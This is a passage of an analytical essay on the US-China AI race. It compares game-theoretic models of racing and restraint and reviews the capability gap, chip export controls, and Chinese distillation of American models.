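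*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions. In its model, both sides get zero if nobody builds superintelligence. If both race, they have equal chances of winning, and the winner gains what the loser loses. The winner might also lose control of its AI, which would be a disaster for both. Restraint can be stable once the chance of losing control exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the disaster. That threshold is 10% if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

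The post replies to Hunter Ash, who had argued that AI differs from nuclear weapons because building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. A country can keep nuclear weapons without firing them, but it could not retaliate after a rival switched on a working superintelligence. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. Under the post's formula, the threshold is that high only if the harm from disaster is no greater than the benefit of winning.

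This shows that restraint could be stable, but not that a state would choose it. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and the chance of doom is just above 10%, a state would have to be almost certain that its rival was holding back. If the chance of doom is 20%, it would need to be about 44% confident. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* correctly notes that a trust dilemma never becomes a prisoner's dilemma, however bad losing is, but a worse loss raises the trust needed. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, a state facing a 20% chance of doom would need 62% confidence instead of 44%.

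In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma that they think advocates of racing have in mind, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and falling behind 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because a race would be more dangerous than its advocates admit, and racing alone to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races, so any doubt about the rival would be a reason to race. They count the dangers of racing only when both sides race, but a state racing alone could also lose control of its AI. Lowering the payoff for racing alone to reflect this would easily fix the problem.

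Their better argument is that a state's choice affects its rival's, since a government that races may convince its opponents that they must race too. This can make restraint the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the last row of the table, if the rival would hold back with 90% probability after seeing restraint but only 10% after seeing racing, restraint is worth 8 on average and racing only 2.1. The argument holds only if the rival can see what the state is doing and has time to respond before the race is over.

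### How the RAND model works

Which of the two games applies depends on how the value of coming first compares with the danger of hurrying. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organization RAND, combines the two in one formula. In its model, two identical countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. AGI is certain to arrive, and exactly one country develops it first.

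The country that comes first receives A, and the other receives B. Two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

Accelerating against a slower rival is worth an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is the improvement in the odds multiplied by the value of coming first instead of second. If this is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as a trust dilemma. Whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the United States and China believe about the prize and the danger, so Abraham and colleagues do not claim that it is one,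 despite their title.

Combining their payoffs with the rule above gives a simple result. A country should hold back when

p > (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

Suppose that first place (A) is worth 10, second place (B) is worth 2, and a slower country has a one in four chance of beating an accelerating one. The advantage of speed is then 0.25 × 8, or 2. If the danger lowers the payoff by 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it lowers the payoff by 4, restraint requires trust above 50%. Doubling the gap between first and second place doubles the trust needed, in this case to 100%, the threshold for a prisoner's dilemma.

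Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with repeated rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn something from ordinary progress in AI. Restraint can then be stable even if the advantage of coming first outweighs the danger, provided each country earns enough more when both go steadily than it would by speeding up alone to offset the net temptation to speed up. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, these extra earnings need to be only a ninth as large as the net temptation, but if the chance is 50%, they must be equally large.

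Steady development probably wouldn't earn a company more than speeding up, because a company that speeds up alone usually expects to win customers. A threat to retaliate is a more promising way to discourage racing. If one country accelerates, the other can respond by accelerating permanently, and both lose the benefits of calmer competition. This threat works best while AGI is still far away. Abraham and colleagues assume the chance of AGI arriving stays constant, but if it rises as AGI gets closer, an arrangement could last for years and then collapse when the countries have little future cooperation left to lose.

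### A model in which a pause can be selfish

Another paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026), gives restraint better prospects. It models a leader and a follower that each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. The argument doesn't require states to care about humanity in general, only about their own interests. The paper's seven authors include Leonard Dung and two people affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

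A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, each state gets −C. A winner that paused has no risk of losing control, while one that raced has a 15% risk, a figure Roussel and colleagues base loosely on surveys of experts. The model also includes the leader's head start and a measure of uncertainty, which sets how far chance can overcome a difference in capability or speed.

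Consider two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race with low uncertainty. Racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The formulas then give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Losing control is bad, but less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a trust dilemma.
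- If C is above about 8.9, a state does best to pause even if its rival races.

Within the middle range, the trust needed falls quickly as C rises. Under the payoff rule, a state should be at least 79% confident in its rival if C is 2, but only 31% if C is 4. If the size of the prize, W, falls from 1 to 0.7, so that the loser keeps some of the benefits, mutual restraint becomes stable when C is above about 0.8 instead of 1.6.

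A leader and follower can also want different things. Suppose the leader is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. Once C is above about 1.4, the leader would rather pause than race, whatever the follower does. But the follower can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, and it will do so until C reaches about 3.6. When C is between those two values, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". This outcome suggests that an agreement may be hardest for the state that is behind, because racing improves its chances most.

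The paper argues that governments increasingly see losing control as costly, citing open letters from researchers, opinion polls, Britain's 2023 AI safety summit and the safety institutes that several countries then set up. These are reasonable signs of concern, but none shows how leaders would weigh a loss of control against victory, which is what C represents. Much of the evidence from governments also predates the Trump administration's turn towards deregulation. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper, acknowledges that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk.

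### Why the models disagree

Both models allow a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma, and in both a bigger prize makes restraint harder. They differ most when a state knows its rival will race. In the RAND model the state should always race too, but in Roussel and colleagues' model it should pause if losing control would be bad enough.

The reason is that the models calculate the danger differently. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries suffer the full harm if either accelerates, so a country that holds back alone gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In the 2026 model, the danger depends on how careful the winner was. A pausing state still has an 18% chance of beating an evenly matched racer, and there is no disaster if it wins, so pausing reduces the overall risk from 15% to about 12%. If C is very large, that reduction is worth more than the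 better chance of winning that comes from racing.

A state that had really paused probably could not win the race, so the 2026 model makes more sense if "pause" means slow and extremely careful development. If a pausing state had no chance against a racing one, the risk would be 15% whether one state raced or two, and a state would never gain by pausing alone. The more optimistic result therefore does not support a unilateral moratorium, though the case for a mutual pause still holds.

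The RAND assumption is also questionable. Two countries rushing against each other may well be more dangerous than one, and Abraham and colleagues say they left out this possibility. If the extra danger were large enough, a country could improve its prospects by holding back even if its rival rushed.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers an even harsher case, in which one state will soon deploy AGI if the other does not. Suppose an AGI costs 1 to deploy, is worth 2 if it causes no catastrophe, and has a 20% chance of causing one, with a loss of 20 for each state. Deploying it has an expected value of −3.4. A state that waits while its rival deploys the same system gets none of the benefit but faces the same risk, for an expected value of −4. Each state therefore prefers to deploy first, even though both would be better off if neither did.

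The prospect of a worse catastrophe does not reduce the incentive to race, because it lowers the value of being first and the value of being second equally. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". A worse catastrophe can even strengthen the incentive if each side thinks its own safety work is better. A state that sees a 20% risk from its own system and a 30% risk from its rival's has an extra reason to go first, and that reason becomes stronger as the catastrophe gets worse. Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive, since a state gains less by being first if the follower receives a substantial part of the benefits.

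This is compatible with the claim that a large danger can make restraint stable, because Tan compares leading with following and leaves out the case in which neither side deploys. Leaving it out is equivalent to setting p to zero in the payoff rule, so R and T no longer matter. Tan acknowledges this when comparing the model with RAND's, which describes countries choosing before a race has begun. A shared danger can therefore help states stay out of a race, but it does much less to stop them once each is convinced that the other is racing.

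Two judgements matter more than the dispute over names, and neither can be derived from these models: whether leaders think losing control of AI would be much worse than losing to their rival, and how confident they could be that the rival was holding back. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that informed leaders should be very worried about losing control, but their suggestion that a modest amount of trust would then be enough is less convincing.

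### What two players and one choice leave out

More rivals would make restraint harder. Suppose that a state needs to be 58% confident that its rivals will hold back before it does the same, as in the second row of the table, and that any one rival could leave it behind. If it has six rivals, trusts each of them at 90%, and they choose independently, it can be only 53% sure that all six will hold back, so it would have less reason for restraint than if it faced a single rival it trusted at 58%.

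The models also treat a country as having a single set of interests. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct the pace of their companies. But a company might profit from a race that was bad for its country, and a president facing an election might care more about a visible lead than a distant risk. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such contests within a country can work against its long-term interests. A race could therefore continue even if each country as a whole would gain if both stopped.

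Both papers assume that the two sides agree about what is at stake. Suppose instead that Chinese leaders prefer mutual restraint but think American leaders value victory above it. They will expect the United States to race and will race too, even though their own preferences fit a trust dilemma. American promises of permanent dominance are harmful here because they suggest to Beijing that T is higher than R for Washington. Inspections and other trust-building measures could raise p, but they would have to overcome what each side has already said about winning.

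Most of these models let each side choose only its pace or whether to go ahead. Others let each side decide how much safety to give up for speed, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage as an option. A follower that can copy the leader's work cheaply loses less by holding back, because it can catch up later. The leader, in turn, gains less by racing ahead. Abraham and colleagues note that a large enough advantage for the second mover could change what both countries choose.

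## Catching up with chips, money and open models

A rival that can catch up quickly and cheaply has less to fear from coming second. Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI in 2026 range from almost nothing to most of a year, mainly because they measure different things.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score and uses it to measure how long Chinese models take to reach the level of American ones. Since 2023 the delay has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, which worries about the dangers of AI, put the delay at six and a half months in late 2026.

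These figures are less exact than they look. Companies release models every few weeks or months, and a Chinese model's score rarely matches an American one's exactly. A blogger known as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing it with the American model that scored just below it overstates the delay, while comparing it with the one just above understates it. Release dates can also mislead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, whereas Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out.

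Governments disagree about how far behind the same model is. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind and that the gap was widening. The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, suspects the agency of a political agenda and points to an independent index on which the gap is steady. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Britain's AI Security Institute put V4 Pro and a Z.AI model only four to seven months behind. The equivalent gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

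The most famous figure, from Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), is much smaller. It is based on scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 2.7%. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) puts the 2023 difference at 17%. The Stanford report concludes that the gap has "effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*).

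But the 2.7% figure is misleading, because Arena scores work like chess ratings and only the number of points between two models matters. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing how often voters would be predicted to prefer each model. A difference of 39 points implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version, by about the same margin, even though the small models do considerably worse on some other tests. Stanford's figure is therefore good evidence that people asking everyday questions would barely notice which country's model had answered, but weak evidence about how the models compare at research or hacking.

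Percentage gaps on other tests vary widely. Bloomberg's research arm put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and at about 3% by autumn, according to Inc. Russia. But in late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, and that Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Measuring the gap in months suits a race better because it shows who reaches a given level first.

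The White House has also estimated the American lead in months. Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* reported that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, put it at three to six months in 2025. He has also put it at six to nine months.

The gap in computing power is far larger. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose work ChinaTalk describes, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each doubling of computing power. The observed lead is shorter, and the think tank attributes about six and a half months of the difference to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

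The ratio depends on whose chips one counts. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the United States' total at only five times China's, counting chips spread across smaller companies and those used for purposes other than AI development. The 16-to-1 ratio is more relevant to a race between leading laboratories, but a government could change it quickly by taking control of its country's chips.

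### What China can build for itself

China's biggest handicap is chipmaking. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. AI chips also need very fast memory, which American rules have kept from China since December 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. It relied on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes for the rest. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

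Chinese companies also have less money. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026). Chinese state funds narrow the gap. They put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023, but that averages less than $8 billion a year, so China would still be far behind even if the state had been investing much faster recently.

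China has plenty of electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, ten times as much as the United States, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. Cheap power partly makes up for inferior chips, which use more of it to do the same work. Software is improving too. In September 2026 DeepSeek announced it was working with Huawei on tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, which could make it easier to move away from Nvidia.

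Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes the Chinese plan as "fast follow". On this account, China expects to take about ten years to catch up in chip production, and until then is trying to keep its models one or two years behind instead of four or five. If that was the plan in late 2025, Chinese laboratories have exceeded it.

### Efficiency and open models

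One way they have done so is by getting more out of each chip. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, its 2025 model, with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for the comparable o1, though the OpenAI figure is a guess. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, saves memory by storing the numbers in one of its models with only four bits each. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds such methods more central to research in China than in America, largely out of necessity. DeepSeek reports that its V4.1 Flash model needs a quarter as much fast memory as its predecessor to keep track of a long text. That is particularly useful in China, which cannot get enough of this memory.

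A Chinese state institute claims that China's leading models are 30.4% more efficient than American ones. Science and Technology Daily reports that the institute divided each model's score by the computing power used to train it. Scores rise slowly as computing power grows, so a small model usually looks good on this measure even if its makers have no special skill.

Epoch doubts that laboratories with few chips can overtake those with many by finding better methods. Most of a laboratory's computing power goes on experiments, so a richer laboratory can test more ideas, and it can also pay for the best researchers. When DeepSeek publishes a better method, American companies can use it too, so greater efficiency closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

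Most leading Chinese companies also release their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download and adapt the models and run them on suitable hardware. This wins users quickly and saves the developer computing power, because the users supply their own. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an article by the investor Sequoia Capital, cites a count in which Alibaba's Qwen was the base for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026.

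The popularity of China's open models brings in little money for chips, however. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. China may benefit more from using the models in factories. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models need less computing power to use, so Chinese manufacturers can use them and collect valuable industrial data without the best chips. Limits on chips for training would not stop manufacturers from doing this.

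### American chips by other routes

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China on 7 October 2022. The original rules limited how fast chips could exchange data, and Nvidia designed compliant, slower versions for China. A year later the Commerce Department replaced that limit with one on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. The department also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through third parties.

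In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled chip sales across much of the world. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it went further and approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, to China. Beijing then told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect China's chip industry.

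Those companies still needed chips, and in 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards. These cards are normally used for games and design, and fall just under the legal limits. 80,000 Hours estimates that American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027.

Some of these chips arrive illegally. One smuggling network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. The highest-profile case came in 2026, when the Justice Department charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with helping to send servers containing Nvidia's best chips to Chinese customers. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Nvidia has said it has strict compliance procedures.

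When Moonshot's Kimi K3 model nearly matched its leading American rivals in July 2026, a White House official accused the company of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. The Straits Times reports that China's government has disputed the allegations and that Moonshot has not responded.

Renting chips has supplied more computing power than smuggling them, and until November 2026 it was generally legal. The Chinese company Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs a cluster of top chips in Norway. Most of the rented chips, however, are in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months.

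The Commerce Department moved to close this route on 16 November 2026. Its new rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The engineers' 300 servers, at the usual eight chips each, would have held about 2,400 chips.

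The rule can cover chips already in a data centre, and operators serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. Officials will decide data-centre applications case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes, so the rule's effect will depend on how many they approve.

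The department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored smuggling. According to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. The announcement also came at an awkward time for diplomacy, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports no breakthrough on chips at that meeting.

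### Whether the controls work

Supporters argue that the controls slow China by denying it computing power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) concludes that they have slowed it substantially, although American officials often acted months late. A company can gather enough chips for one impressive training run, but finding enough for a whole industry to run experiments and serve customers is much harder. China can therefore produce a model like R1 and still be short of chips.

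People on the Chinese side describe the same shortage. Li Xiuquan, of the state institute that measured efficiency, says China still falls short in high-performance computing. Early in 2026 Tang Jie of Z.AI said the gap with American AI might be widening. Enforcement can also reduce China's imports. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

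By late November 2026 there were early signs that the latest tightening was having an effect. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Z.AI had delayed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips, and that data centres in the region had idle capacity. It suggests that the Chinese delay could grow to nine months if American companies also succeed in blocking distillation. These reports came within weeks of the rule, so they show how companies reacted to it and to earlier pressure, but it is too early to see a lasting effect on models.

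It is harder to say how much of the gap the controls explain. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that they make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. By the Institute for Progress's conversion, that would set China back only about two months. AI Futures Project also reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, which would set them back over six months. Kyle Chan, testifying to a House committee in April 2026, likewise blamed the shortage on both export controls and limited capital. The two causes overlap, since companies will spend less on chips if export controls stop them from buying the ones they want.

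Critics reply that scarcity has made Chinese companies better. In CSET's *DeepSeek's release of an open-weight frontier AI model*, John Bansemer and Kyle Miller think that a lack of computing power probably prompted some of DeepSeek's innovations. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap fell from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the controls. But the gap might have narrowed sooner without them, and two or three months is well below most other estimates. Epoch finds no large change in the gap over time. Scarcity may well encourage ingenuity, but an ingenious company would still do better with more chips.

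The stronger criticism is that the controls push China toward self-sufficiency. When Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200, it gave up better chips to guarantee Huawei and others a market. It would have had less reason to do this if it trusted its foreign supply. The controls also give Chinese leaders an example of the containment they already complain about, and any new rule that closes a loophole gives them another, even if American officials sincerely regard it as defensive.

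Both sides of this dispute could be right about different periods. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because China cannot expand chip production that fast, but is much less sure about the longer run. If AGI arrives within those few years, even a delay of several months could matter a lot, and a future Chinese chip industry would come too late. If it takes a decade or more, the controls may have helped to create a rival that no longer needs American chips. The case for controls is therefore strongest if AGI arrives soon, as advocates of racing expect, but a follower would then also have the least time to catch up by legitimate means.

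Companies in the debate have a commercial interest in its outcome. Nvidia wants to sell to China, and Anthropic, which calls the controls "incredibly successful", competes with the companies they restrict.

### Why second place is cheaper

Chinese laboratories have stayed within about seven months of American ones with a fraction of the computing power, and even distillation may not fully explain how. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another, who blocks the wind.

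The leader helps its rivals most by showing them that something can be done. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after the first one did. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories followed within months, sometimes using several times less computing power. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite having little public information. OpenAI also seems to have influenced what DeepSeek chose to work on. A source told AI Under Heaven, for *The Imitation Trap*, that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

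The follower can then skip many of the leader's failed experiments. It can also wait to buy data sets and training environments, which are simulated tasks on which a model practises. Leading laboratories pay a premium for these when they are new, and vendors often sell the same products far more cheaply months later. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that the advantages of following, taken together, are worth somewhat more to China than the six and a half months attributed to distillation.

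These savings are limited. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. Followers also can't skip research altogether. According to Epoch's data, Z.AI and another Chinese company, MiniMax, still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

Following the leader also becomes less useful as the follower catches up, because there is less left to copy. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, has banned his company's AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven cites a Chinese press report in which he said that distillation could keep narrowing the gap but made it hard to surpass the leader. In 2024 DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng warned that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original. The ability to stay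 six months behind the leader cannot fully reassure a country that fears permanent second place.

### What a short lead is worth

A leader has limited time to profit from each advance. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America’s AI* (2026) puts American spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at about $700 billion and argues that cheap Chinese models threaten the return on it. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* finds that in each new era of AI, open models have matched the closed model that began it in half the time they took in the previous era. According to the Chinese institute's figures, leading Chinese models cost about a quarter as much to use as comparable American ones.

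Still, being first keeps some of its value because the leader can pull ahead again. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for intelligence in July 2026 but slipped to ninth by September as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Customers who need the best model have a reason to keep paying for it. But the leader must keep spending to stay ahead, and some of that spending helps the follower.

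The military value of such a lead is more doubtful. By the Gulf War comparison, a seven-month lead would be decisive only if technology advanced about 35 to 50 times as fast as normal. If China fell 13 months behind, 18 to 28 times would be enough. Restraint also requires less trust when catching up is cheap, and more when controls prevent catching up.

Close following also means that a leader could slow down without necessarily losing the lead. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the balance might change little. That seems plausible for a modest slowdown but less convincing for a long one, since Chinese researchers make real advances of their own and would eventually have to rely on them.

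Americans who want a bigger lead before they slow down have not settled how big it should be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. If they always want to be further ahead, no lead will be large enough for them to slow down and work on safety.

Automated AI research could make being in second place a much bigger disadvantage, because it favours whoever has more chips. Epoch expects it to widen the gap between the leader and its followers within a few years, even if the ratio of their computing power stays the same. The leader could also keep its best models to itself. It would lose the revenue from selling them, but a follower can learn much less from a model it can't use, unless it steals the weights.

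## Copying and stealing the leader's models

The further ahead a leader is, the more a follower gains by stealing its models. Copying a model that is three years ahead of the follower's best saves twelve times as much time as copying one that is three months ahead, but it isn't twelve times as hard. A leader with more to lose can spend more on protection. But as RAND (2024) explains in *Securing AI Model Weights*, states reuse the hacking tools they develop, so one more operation costs them much less than developing the tools did.

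Running a stolen model is far cheaper than creating one. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimated cost of less than half a cent for a model to process 1,000 tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. The most powerful models now require billions of dollars of investment, according to the Greek news outlet Proto Thema.

Faster AI research could make first place decisive. It would also make stealing the leader's models more valuable, because each month of the leader's head start would represent more progress.

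What the follower gains depends on what it takes:

- By distilling a public model, it can imitate some of the model's abilities.
- By learning the leader's research secrets, such as a better training method, it can build better models of its own, provided it has the chips and engineers.
- By stealing the weights, it gets the leader's model itself, ready to run.

### Training on the leader's answers

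To distil a model, a company sends it many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful, because the new model can learn the method as well as the result. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies' terms of use forbid rivals to distil their models, and the companies restrict access from China. Chinese companies have got around the restrictions by using resellers that hide where requests come from and by spreading requests over many accounts.

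In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had run distillation campaigns against its Claude models, making more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* (2026). The same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. ASIS International, a security association, reports that executives from Anthropic and OpenAI have since told a House committee that they had detected such activity from China.

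In a White House memo on 23 April 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. AP (2026) reported that the administration would help companies identify the campaigns. The day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a bill to name the organisations responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). But Kratsios conceded that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

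The most detailed accusation comes from an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI released on 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports that by mid-2026 Z.AI alone had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning.

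China rejected the accusation the next day. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reported that a foreign ministry spokeswoman attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". The Commerce Ministry called the charge baseless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It described distillation as normal industry practice and accused the United States of a double standard, saying that American developers distil Chinese models too. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) includes a translation of the ministry's statement.

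The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and the American agencies acknowledge this. Its comparison is weaker, because Chinese companies generally publish their models for others to adapt, whereas the American companies had told these customers not to use theirs. A general denial also does not refute Anthropic's specific figures.

### How much China owes to distillation

Chinese companies very likely distilled American models on a large scale. The advisory is much less convincing about how much this helped them.

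The dates in its account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, but at least eight of the twelve came out later. CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures* covered the launch of one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, in May 2025. Another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after even the agencies' own dates of late 2024 to mid-2025.

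DeepSeek later released updated versions of both models, and the agencies may have meant those. In that case the list could be broadly accurate, but it would not explain how DeepSeek built the original R1, which alarmed Washington in January 2025, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, were available early enough to have helped. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download and adapt, so using it was hardly theft.

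The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The figure is certainly a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent. But Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that DeepSeek had said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. They cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Counting that spending makes DeepSeek's apparent achievement much less remarkable, however much it copied.

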